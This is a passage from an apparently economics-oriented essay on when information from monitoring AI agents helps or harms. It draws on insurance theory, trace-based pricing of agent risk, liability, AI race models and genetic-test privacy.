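Every firm in the last three rows requires approvals, and the certainty equivalents include their cost. Full cover without checks is worse than no insurance, because its price has to reflect careless use. Partial cover is better. Requiring approvals lowers a firm's utility by 0.4 and the chance of an error by 0.2, so a firm will do it only if an error would lower its utility by at least 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 units. The insurer must therefore leave about half of the loss with the firm. If the insurer can verify from a log that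 the firm required approvals, it can safely cover the whole loss.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives the general rule. Let a be how careful the customer is, x the outcome and y some further signal, such as a log. If f is the probability of seeing x and y together, and fₐ is how fast that probability changes with care, the best contract leaves the customer with wealth w such that

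1/u′(w) = λ + μ fₐ/f

where λ and μ are constants, and μ is positive when the insurer cannot see care directly. The contract should depend on y whenever fₐ/f does. In other words, even a noisy signal is useful if it adds to what the outcome already shows about the customer's care. A signal that shows only luck does not help in this way.

In Holmström's model, the signal arrives after the parties have signed a contract that specifies how they will use it. A signal that arrives before they sign and predicts who will suffer a loss can prevent them from agreeing on a contract. In the table, such a signal leaves firms with 84.64, the same as they would have without insurance.

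Real monitors often give both kinds of information. A poor test score may show that a firm made an avoidable mistake, such as choosing a cheap agent or giving it too many permissions. It may also show that the agent has a flaw nobody could have foreseen. An insurer that charges more for avoidable mistakes gives its customers a reason to be careful, but if it also charges more for unforeseeable flaws, it makes them bear a risk they wanted to insure.

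### Using audits and agent logs to set prices

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using all of these signals. Ordinary actuarial methods rely on years of past claims, but agents change too quickly for that. Insurers would instead test each customer's system, often by having people attack it, and use the scores in place of claims records. They would adjust the price to reflect the system's design, its safeguards and the customer's industry, then add a charge for the chance of many claims at once. Later, model providers would give insurers telemetry, which is continuous data about how customers use their agents.

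Some insurers already work this way. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. The San Francisco startup Harbor, which has raised $10 million, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of such pricing. Its method uses traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent does, to score each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so under this method an agent that only reads files cannot cause a loss. The method then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and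 the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim.

In 25,000 simulated tasks, a single price for every user of a product differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, as in the adverse selection example, and the price rose for those who remained.

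These figures show only what accurate pricing could do, because the researchers set the losses with their own rules, and a method that uses the same information should do well. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by these rules, but could not show that the dollar amounts were right. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score ranked a bad trace above a good one only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

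Xu and colleagues also prove a result that measures the risk such pricing creates. Let Y be the claim, X the product, and Z the product together with the customer and the trace. Using Z instead of X reduces the average squared pricing error by

E[Var(E[Y | Z] | X)]

This is also the variance of fair premiums among customers of the same product. For a customer who could not have predicted its trace, the formula therefore measures how uncertain its premium is. The more the trace improves the insurer's pricing, the more premium risk this customer bears.

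Whether that matters depends on why premiums differ. A bank already knows that its agents handle large payments, so it learns nothing new from a higher price. But if two identical firms give identical agents the same task, and one agent happens to take a dangerous route, charging that firm more makes it pay for bad luck. Xu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by setting prices from completed past traces and using the current trace only to stop or review actions, under rules fixed in advance.

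Those interventions produced the clearest benefit, while accurate prices alone did not reduce losses. On 1,000 real coding traces with hypothetical dollar losses, using the trace to decide when to intervene cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent. This protected customers as well as a panel of AI reviewers did, but sent 19 per cent of tasks for review, compared with 51 per cent for the panel. In the simulation, when insurers needed a lot of capital to cover extreme losses, interventions based on monitoring also prevented enough losses to raise the share of tasks worth insuring from 51.5 to 67.5 per cent.

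Better logs can also reduce a business's insurance cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers cannot enforce an exclusion for upstream model failures unless logs show what caused a loss. An insurer might therefore pay a claim under an ambiguous policy today but refuse a similar claim once the business's logs improve. But an insurer that can enforce the exclusion may be more willing to cover other losses.

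### What happens when insurance is patchy

So far we have mostly compared complete insurance with none. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (Green 1981) shows why partial insurance is harder to analyze.

He first proves the result mentioned earlier, that news before trading cannot help everyone if markets are complete and people start with no information. For each state of the world, he averages each person's consumption across the possible announcements. A risk-averse person likes this average at least as much as the varying amounts. Everyone could have these averages at once, because they use no more goods in total. But no such arrangement can make everyone better off than trading without news does, so at least one person does no better with the news.

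This argument fails when some contracts do not exist, because people may then be unable to average their wealth across everything a monitor might report. If every insurer excludes some of the damage an agent can do, the agent's users are in this position, and the monitor's news might help them all. Green's theorem is also limited to comparing news with no news at all. If people already have some information, more of it can benefit everyone even when they can insure against everything.

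Green then studies a producer who can only agree to sell goods later at a fixed price, whatever happens. If this market opens only after the news, the news can leave the producer worse off. If it opens both before and after, any news is at least as good as none, because the producer can make the same deal as without news and keep it. But more precise news may still be worse than less precise news, because trading early guarantees only that the producer does no worse than with no news, and the prices that would have followed the less precise news are no longer available. Adding options, which let people choose later whether to trade at an agreed price, makes better information almost always beneficial when there are finitely many states. Green assumes throughout that the price equals the average future price given what people know. AI insurers that add large charges for uncertainty would not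 meet this condition.

Gottardi and Rahi make the trade-off exact in their example with two people and two shocks. Let the shocks have sizes α and β, and let utility from consumption c be c − (a/2)c². The available assets let people insure α partly and β not at all. If Δ is the share of the possible benefit from insuring α that they miss, the effect of news on each person's expected utility is:

- (a/2)[β² − (1 − Δ)α²] if it reveals α
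- (a/2)Δα² if it reveals β

In the first expression, β² is the gain from insuring fully against β, and (1 − Δ)α² is the lost insurance against α. If people miss a tenth of the benefit from insuring against α, news about α hurts them unless β is at least about 95 per cent as large as α. News about β helps them, because they had no insurance against β to lose and the same assets now let them insure completely against α.

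For AI, α might be the errors that a policy covers, and β the damage it excludes. A public report that predicts excluded damage does not destroy any insurance, and may make it easier to choose cover for the rest. Gottardi and Rahi conclude that as markets become more complete, the Hirshleifer effect grows stronger and the benefit of adjusting insurance in response to new information shrinks. Monitoring that does not reduce insurance in 2026 might therefore reduce it in a more complete market.

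Public information can also help when people have private information. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, model people whose incomes vary between high and low. They can insure one another, but anyone can leave the arrangement and live on their own income from then on. Each person receives a private and a public forecast of their next income.

People with high incomes are the most tempted to leave, especially if their private forecast is good. The others cannot see that forecast, so they have to offer everyone with a high income and the same public forecast enough to keep the most optimistic of them from leaving. More precise private forecasts therefore always reduce welfare in this model.

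When public forecasts become more accurate, people with a good one demand more to stay and people with a bad one accept less. If private forecasts are poor, the first effect is larger, so more accurate public forecasts worsen insurance. They improve it when private forecasts are accurate, because someone with a good private forecast already expects a high income. A good public forecast then changes little, but a bad one makes them much more willing to stay. In one of the paper's illustrations, the two effects cancel out when private forecasts are 70 per cent accurate, and more accurate public forecasts help when private ones are 80 or 90 per cent accurate.

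This could apply to a mutual of AI developers, who know more about their own models than outsiders do and might leave if they thought their models were safer than average. A credible public audit could make a developer with a bad result more willing to stay. But the benefit may be small. In Denderski and Stoltenberg's two-period calculations, better public forecasts were worth between 0.04 and 0.16 per cent of consumption. In their application to countries, risk-sharing improved ten times as much when governments published what they already knew as when the International Monetary Fund made better forecasts.

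### Which AI harms could show the effect today?

In 2026 few AI harms are both insurable and predictable enough for early public news to show who will bear them.

| Harm | Who bears it | Insurance in 2026 | What early public news could destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes an error at one firm | That firm | Several policies, with limits up to $50 million | Cover that firms have yet to buy or renew |
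| A copyright claim over a model's output | One firm | Policies and provider indemnities | New policies, but not indemnities already in force |
| Deepfake fraud | One firm | Response costs, and disputed cover for stolen money | Little, because victims are hard to predict |
| Employees' unapproved use of AI | One firm | No explicit cover | Little, beyond silent cover |
| Failure of a widely used model | Many firms | No product for the combined loss | Little that the users could have shared |
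| A catastrophe caused by one developer | The developer and the public | Proposals only | A future mutual of developers |

Monitoring is most likely to reduce insurance for a small business that relies on an agent and could buy a policy like Cowbell's. If a public monitor showed that the agent was unusually likely to make expensive errors, insurers might charge the business much more or refuse to cover it. The business would lose most if it had not known about the problem and could not easily switch to another agent. Current monitors rarely give such specific warnings.

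A perfect public list of the victims is worth more to the thousand firms when none of them can buy insurance. If withdrawing an agent costs $20,000, the list is worth about $5,700 to each firm in that case, compared with about $4,300 when they could otherwise have bought full cover at a fair price.

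## Can monitoring do harm when developers do not bear the full cost?

The firms in the earlier examples stopped using a dangerous agent because they would otherwise have suffered the loss themselves. Developers often make that decision when part of the harm would fall on other people, who have no say. Monitoring can then lead a developer to do something that profits it but harms others by more than it gains, even if nobody dislikes risk and there is no insurance to lose.

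*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI agents have access to many systems, so that a breach could also hurt customers, partners and critical infrastructure. Fear of a breach may make the firm deploy less AI than it would if there were no such risk, but still more than is best for society.

### When the developer pays for part of the harm

Suppose a developer can earn $20 million by deploying an agent. There is an even chance that the agent is harmful, in which case it causes other people $100 million in losses, and the developer must pay 60 per cent of that amount. Everyone cares only about expected values, so welfare is the developer's expected earnings minus the total expected harm, whoever pays for it.

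Without a monitor, the developer expects 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 from deploying, so it does not deploy. This is also the right choice for society, which would lose 30 on average from deployment. Welfare is therefore 0.

Now add a monitor that classifies the agent correctly with probability q. After a clear result, the chance of harm is 1 − q. The developer deploys if 20 is more than 60(1 − q), which means that q must be above 2/3. But society gains only if 20 is more than 100(1 − q), which means that q must be above 0.8. The result is clear half the time, so once the developer acts on it, expected welfare is

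W(q) = ½[20 − 100(1 − q)] = 50q − 40

| Accuracy of the monitor | Developer's expected gain | Other people's expected gain | Welfare | Welfare if the developer pays for all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | −6 | −5 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Any monitor with an accuracy between 2/3 and 0.8 makes society worse off than having no monitor. The damage is greatest just above 2/3, where the developer starts to deploy and welfare drops from 0 to about −6.7. Further improvements in accuracy raise welfare, which reaches 10 with a perfect monitor.

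Blackwell's theorem still holds for the developer, which never loses from a more accurate monitor. The theorem does not cover the people who bear the other 40 per cent of the harm, because they do not choose whether to deploy. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, its interests are the same as society's, so it deploys only when q is above 0.8 and the harmful range disappears.

This mechanism differs from Hirshleifer's. The perfect monitor in the two-firm example left total wealth unchanged and hurt the firms by making them bear a risk they could have shared. Here the monitor lowers average wealth, and would do so even if everyone were indifferent to risk. The remedies also differ. Full liability would not have helped the two firms, because each already bore all of its own loss.

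The harmful range depends on how much of the harm the developer pays for:

| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Welfare without a monitor | Accuracy at which a monitor reduces welfare | Largest reduction | Welfare with a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | None | 0 | −30 |
| 30% | −30 | None | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 60% to 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 0 | 67% to 80% | 6.7 | 10 |
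| 80% | 0 | 75% to 80% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | None | 0 | 10 |

A developer that pays for less than 40 per cent of the harm deploys even without a monitor, so a monitor cannot make matters worse. If it pays for less than 20 per cent, it deploys even when it knows the agent is harmful, so even a perfect monitor is useless. Monitoring does harm only when liability is strong enough to stop the developer from deploying without a monitor, but too weak to make it careful after a clear result.

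Even a developer that is fully liable in law may not bear the full cost of a harm. If it has assets of 60, it cannot pay for a harm of 100. Requiring it to insure, as Trout proposes for catastrophic risks, could solve this if the insurer bases the premium on the monitor's result. After a clear result from a 70 per cent monitor, full cover would cost 30, which is more than the developer would earn, so it would not deploy. The two firms wanted to avoid a premium that changes with the monitor's result, but such a premium is useful here because it makes the developer pay for a risk it would otherwise impose on other people.

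The example also assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit of deployment. If it instead captures a share b of the benefit B and pays for a share s of the harm H, it deploys when the chance of harm is below bB/(sH), while society gains when the chance is below B/H. The two limits are the same when b = s. If users gained another 13.3 that the developer could not charge for, a developer that paid for 60 per cent of the harm would already make the right choice.

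A developer that pays for all the harm but captures little of the benefit can be too cautious, and a monitor may make this worse. Suppose the chance of harm is only 10 per cent, and deployment gains the developer 20 and users 60. Without a monitor, the developer deploys. With a monitor that is right 70 per cent of the time, a bad result raises the chance of harm to 20.6 per cent. The developer would then lose 0.6 on average by deploying, so it withholds the agent, even though society would have gained 59.4 on average. Bad results come 34 per cent of the time, so the monitor reduces expected welfare by about 20.

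In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of whether laboratories should publish their models' weights, a laboratory can err in either direction. It may release weights too freely if this attracts users or establishes a technical standard while other people bear the harm from misuse. It may also restrict access too much because restriction protects its subscription revenue.

### Safer systems and bolder deployment

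Monitoring can also make a system safer by blocking some of its harmful actions. A developer might then give the system more freedom, a response economists call risk compensation.

Suppose the same developer, which pays for 60 per cent of any harm, can deploy either a restricted agent or an unrestricted one. The restricted agent earns 20 and has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. The unrestricted agent earns 30 and has a 25 per cent chance of causing the same harm. The developer expects to net 17 from the restricted agent and 15 from the unrestricted one, so it deploys the restricted agent. Expected welfare is 20 − 5 = 15.

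A monitor that blocks one in five of the unrestricted agent's failures reduces that agent's chance of harm to 20 per cent. The developer now expects 18 from it and switches to it, which raises the chance of harm from 5 to 20 per cent and lowers welfare to 10. If the monitor blocked three in five failures, the switch would still raise the chance of harm, to 10 per cent, but welfare would rise to 20. More risk is therefore not always bad. If the developer paid for all the harm, it would switch only when the extra earnings were worth the extra risk to society.

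*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds a similar effect in races between states. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the danger by less than expected, and may even increase it. In risk compensation, the developer takes more risk because the system has become less dangerous to use, although partial liability makes the response too strong. This differs from moral hazard, in which people are careless because somebody else bears the loss.

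### Racing when rivals share the danger

Making each developer bear its own losses may not be enough if a disaster would also ruin its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a leading developer with a planner who also counts the loss to the developer in second place. Suppose deployment costs I, succeeds with probability π, and otherwise costs each of the two developers D. If the winner takes everything, deployment is worthwhile for the leader when the prize is more than

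[I + (1 − π)D]/π

Each developer is in effect liable for half the disaster, so the planner replaces D with 2D. If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100, the leader deploys if the prize exceeds 37.5, while the planner would require a prize above 62.5.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman ask how much such rivals should know about each other. They model n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

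Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is high, differences in capability usually affect who wins more than differences in safety do. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium).

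Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases:

- **No team knows any capability, including its own.** All teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Reducing s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when s = μ/(en), or teams choose complete safety if this is above 1.
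- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** More capable teams can afford to be safer, and choose s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The best team wins, and only its lead Δ over the second team matters. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ. It would then get s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1.

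Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
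| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows nothing might already be well ahead, in which case cutting corners would only add risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster is likely only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. When they know everyone's capabilities, a disaster is likely if the top two teams are close. As μ rises, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance of a close race. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowing more "the curse of too much information". But when enmity and μ are both low, sharing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private.

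The teams would prefer to know less. With e = 1 and μ = 2, each team's expected utility is 0.5 if no team knows any team's capability, 0.33 if each team knows only its own, and 0.29 if every team knows all of them. As in Hirshleifer's case, everyone would agree beforehand to do without the information. The teams lose here because they take fewer precautions, whereas the loss in Hirshleifer's case arises because people can no longer insure.

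In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is no longer realistic for companies that sell competing AI systems. The useful comparison in 2026 is therefore between private and public knowledge, and the model's result for that comparison depends on enmity and μ.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. When e is 0.5, μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because it is less likely that all of them are weak. On a related question, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which finds that dividing the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

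### When knowing about rivals makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, the probability that state i wins is

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, k is capability minus safety, and m is how decisive the race is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

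When capabilities are public knowledge, states compete less if one is far ahead, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. But if they learn that they are nearly level, they take more risks to get ahead.

Luck weakens the second effect. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. If one reduces its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth ηs more than losing, where η is enmity. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it wins half the time. In equilibrium, both states choose s = 2/(ηm), or complete safety if this is above 1. When η is 0.9, they take every precaution as long as m is below about 2.2. When m is 10, their safety level is only 0.22. In the model without luck, equally capable teams take no precautions.

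In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below about 6 and less dangerous above that. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. In general, public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, and usually only if enmity is also high. In a forum summary of the paper, they conclude that it is better to reveal capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs.

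They also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running dangerous tests. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, as with partial liability, and the risk rises. This case seems closer to AI than one in which only the winner's system matters, because several companies deploy powerful models at the same time.

Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check this and believed they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. In the space race, information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union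 was ahead but within reach, and the Americans launched a satellite four months later.

These cases are weak evidence. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so it is not obvious that one race should be classed as having private information and the other public. It is also hard to measure how decisive the states believed each race would be.

A race with a wide gap can be more dangerous than a close one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable developer that trails a leader it strongly opposes may gamble on a risky technology, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found some support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved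 them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their own risk of a setback. Participants tended to choose unsafe development more when they were behind, and they chose it more often after their opponent had done so.

The evidence that participants copied their opponent is stronger than the evidence for an effect of being behind, which was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their planned tests found no effect. Participants always saw their opponent's choices, so the experiment does not show whether they would have chosen more safely without that information. Unlike a shared disaster, a setback also hurt only the person who took the risk.

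### When developers can respond to each other

The teams modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, so they cannot agree to slow down and then check that the others have done so. Information about rivals is more useful when teams can make and check such agreements.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change how fast they develop AI, from a speed of 0 to a speed of 1. Meanwhile, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let λ be the effective rate at which disasters arrive in a race, α the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. Among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions:

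- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and cannot keep each other at the pace of safety research.
- If λ is between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is higher still, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to the safe pace is.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

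Now suppose a firm can see its rival's progress only after the rival deploys it, following a fixed delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat can build a larger lead before the other firm responds. If λ is a constant 0.7 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the safe pace can last only if the delay is below about 0.2 units of time. A firm racing at full speed for that long would raise its profits by almost half. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

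In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops development can never restart, and faster monitoring is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that firms may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped. But if each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop, somewhat faster monitoring can do harm at intermediate levels of trust. It can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first. Even faster monitoring restores that equilibrium.

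### When others react to what you know

A person deciding alone can ignore unwelcome information, but in a game, other people may change their behaviour because they expect the person to use it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that almost every game can have a negative marginal value of information, unless there are limits on how the game may change. In one of their examples, moving first is an advantage, so a player who sees the other's move before choosing has more information but is worse off.

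The amount of information can also matter. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player can buy a chance of learning the other's move. A small chance helps the buyer, but if information becomes cheap enough, the other player chooses a safe option more often to avoid being exploited, and the buyer does worse.

A result from October 2026 applies this to AI. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker does not know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The payoffs are:

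| Attacker's choice | Defender gets, if strong | Defender gets, if weak | Attacker gets, if defender is strong | Attacker gets, if defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender gets 2.

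The outcome changes if we add a competent AI that shares the defender's goals, knows whether the defender is strong, and can publish proof. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof and the attacker stays away. If the AI publishes nothing, the attacker therefore infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5, which is much worse than without the AI.

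Private advice can also do harm. In another of their games, an AI that tells only the defender about the state of the world lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker changes its move, expecting the defender to use the advice.

The AI could avoid both losses if it could commit in advance to saying nothing useful. An automated security audit might create the same problem if companies published only good results, since attackers could then look for companies that had published nothing. The result depends on the example's payoffs, though. If the attacker would otherwise choose the major attack against everyone, proof of strength would protect strong defenders and leave weak ones no worse off.

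### Rivals' capabilities and a system's harms

The race models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues are about what developers know of each other's capabilities, so they do not show that knowing how often a system causes harm is dangerous. A rival can learn little about who will build the next powerful model from a record of an agent's invoice errors. But a test of whether a model can do AI research without help may reveal both a danger and how far ahead its developer is.

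Information about harm can make developers more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms know how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If they were unsure, evidence that λ was above the upper limit would give them a reason to slow down. Evidence that λ was below the lower limit would encourage them to race, though the race would be less dangerous than they had feared.

But a report about harm can change the race even if it reveals nothing about capability, because repairs take time. Suppose two developers are in a fully decisive race with an enmity of 1, and everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.6. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its system also has an unknown flaw that will cause a disaster with probability f even if the other precautions work, so the chance of success is 0.6(1 − f).

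If a public audit finds the flaw and the repair shortens the leader's lead by 0.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. The audit then raises the chance of success only if f is above two-thirds. If the repair shortens the lead by only 0.1, the audit helps whenever f is above one-sixth. If both developers face the same audit and lose the same amount of time to repairs, the lead stays at 0.6, and finding the flaw helps however small f is.

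## Would it help to limit who sees the results?

A public audit can affect a race between developers, an insurance premium and a customer's choice of agent at the same time, because everyone reads the same report. A monitor could instead give the developer a detailed report and give the insurance market a rough grade, or nothing. Whoever decides whether to deploy or repair an agent needs the most precise evidence available, but the Hirshleifer effect arises only when people who buy and sell insurance learn too much before they trade.

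Suppose again that two firms each have 100, in thousands of dollars, and that an agent's error will cost exactly one of them 64. A perfect monitor reports only to the developer, which can repair the agent at the firm in danger for 60. The developer charges both firms 30 in advance, and neither learns which of them needed the repair. Each firm is then left with 70 for certain. Without a monitor, they could each secure 68 by insuring each other, and a public monitor gave them a certainty equivalent of 66.62. Restricting the report therefore leaves the firms as well off as a contract signed before the report would.

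This works because the firms know as little as their insurers do. Now suppose nobody can repair the agent, the monitor names the right firm with probability q, and the firms see the result but insurers do not. Insurers sell only full cover, at a single price equal to the average payout. If both firms buy it, the price is 32. The firm the monitor did not name has an expected utility of 6 + 4q without insurance, so it buys only if q is below about 56 per cent. Above that, it drops out and the price for the named firm rises to 64q.

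| Accuracy of the monitor | Certainty equivalent if everyone sees the result | Certainty equivalent if only the firms see it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.00 | 68.00 |
| 55% | 67.96 | 68.00 |
| 60% | 67.85 | 66.00 |
| 75% | 67.05 | 65.70 |
| 90% | 65.50 | 64.90 |
| 100% | 64.00 | 64.00 |

Hiding the result from insurers helps slightly when the monitor is weak. Once the monitor is good enough that the safer firm stops buying insurance, hiding the result does more harm than publishing it. Insurers could win back some of that firm's business with a small policy that the firm the monitor named would not want, but hiding the result would still be worse than publishing it.

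### Genetic tests and Huntington's disease

Genetic tests raise the same problem, and some governments restrict how insurers use the results. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic results to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, although some states have passed wider bans. A ban protects people with bad results from higher premiums. It may also encourage testing. In the experiment by Bardey and colleagues, far more people took a test when they could hide a bad result from insurers. Firms might likewise test their AI agents more thoroughly if a bad result could not raise their premiums.

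The drawback of a ban is that customers can act on information that insurers cannot use. In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) measured how people act with such information by studying Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. Patients need some kind of care for at least ten years on average. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a test can show for certain whether they did.

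The data came from a study that had followed about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada since 1999. All of them had a close relative with the disease, and none had symptoms or had taken the test when they joined. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months, and roughly a tenth chose to take the test during the study. Oster and colleagues compared the participants' insurance with that of Americans aged 65 or under in a national survey.

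Insurers' application forms asked whether a person had been diagnosed with Huntington's, but did not yet ask about genetic tests or family history. A typical customer could expect a long-term care policy to return 82 cents for each dollar of premiums. A 40-year-old with a 50% chance of carrying the mutation could expect $2.40, and a known carrier almost $4.

| Group | Share with long-term care insurance |
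|---|---|
| General population | 9.9% |
| General population, weighted to match the ages in the study | 8.2% |
| At risk, not tested | 24.8% |
| Tested, not a carrier | 18.8% |
| Tested, carrier | 49.2% |

The most informative comparison is between tested carriers and tested non-carriers, because both groups wanted to know and chance decided who had inherited the mutation. It uses only 71 observations of carriers and 32 of non-carriers, some of them repeat interviews with the same person. Oster and colleagues also had to infer the test results from later symptoms or from what people said about their own risk. After they adjusted for age, income and other differences, the gap was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence for much higher ownership among everyone at risk is stronger.

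Oster and colleagues then simulated a market with one insurer, in which a small share of customers are high-risk and know they will almost certainly need care, while the rest have no unusual information about their risk. If the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, it charges everyone about $1,350 a year, and about 7 per cent of ordinary customers and 35 per cent of high-risk ones buy insurance. As the high-risk share grows, the premium rises only a little until that share passes about 2.5 per cent. The insurer then does better by selling only to high-risk customers, at a price no ordinary customer will pay.

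Below that point, privacy raises consumers' total gain: high-risk people pay far less than their care will cost, while ordinary customers pay a little more. Above it, showing the results to insurers would help ordinary customers and hurt nobody, because high-risk people already pay the full price for their risk. In 2009 at most 0.1 per cent of the population could have learned from a test that they were in the high-risk group, so the researchers thought privacy was still the better policy for consumers as a whole.

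The 2.5 per cent figure is rough. It rises to 5 per cent under another assumption about demand, and the simulation assumes that people with other diseases would behave like people at risk of Huntington's. But the abrupt change resembles the one in the two-firm table. AI insurance may be closer to such a change than long-term care insurance was, because developers and large customers routinely test their own agents and usually see the results before any insurer does.

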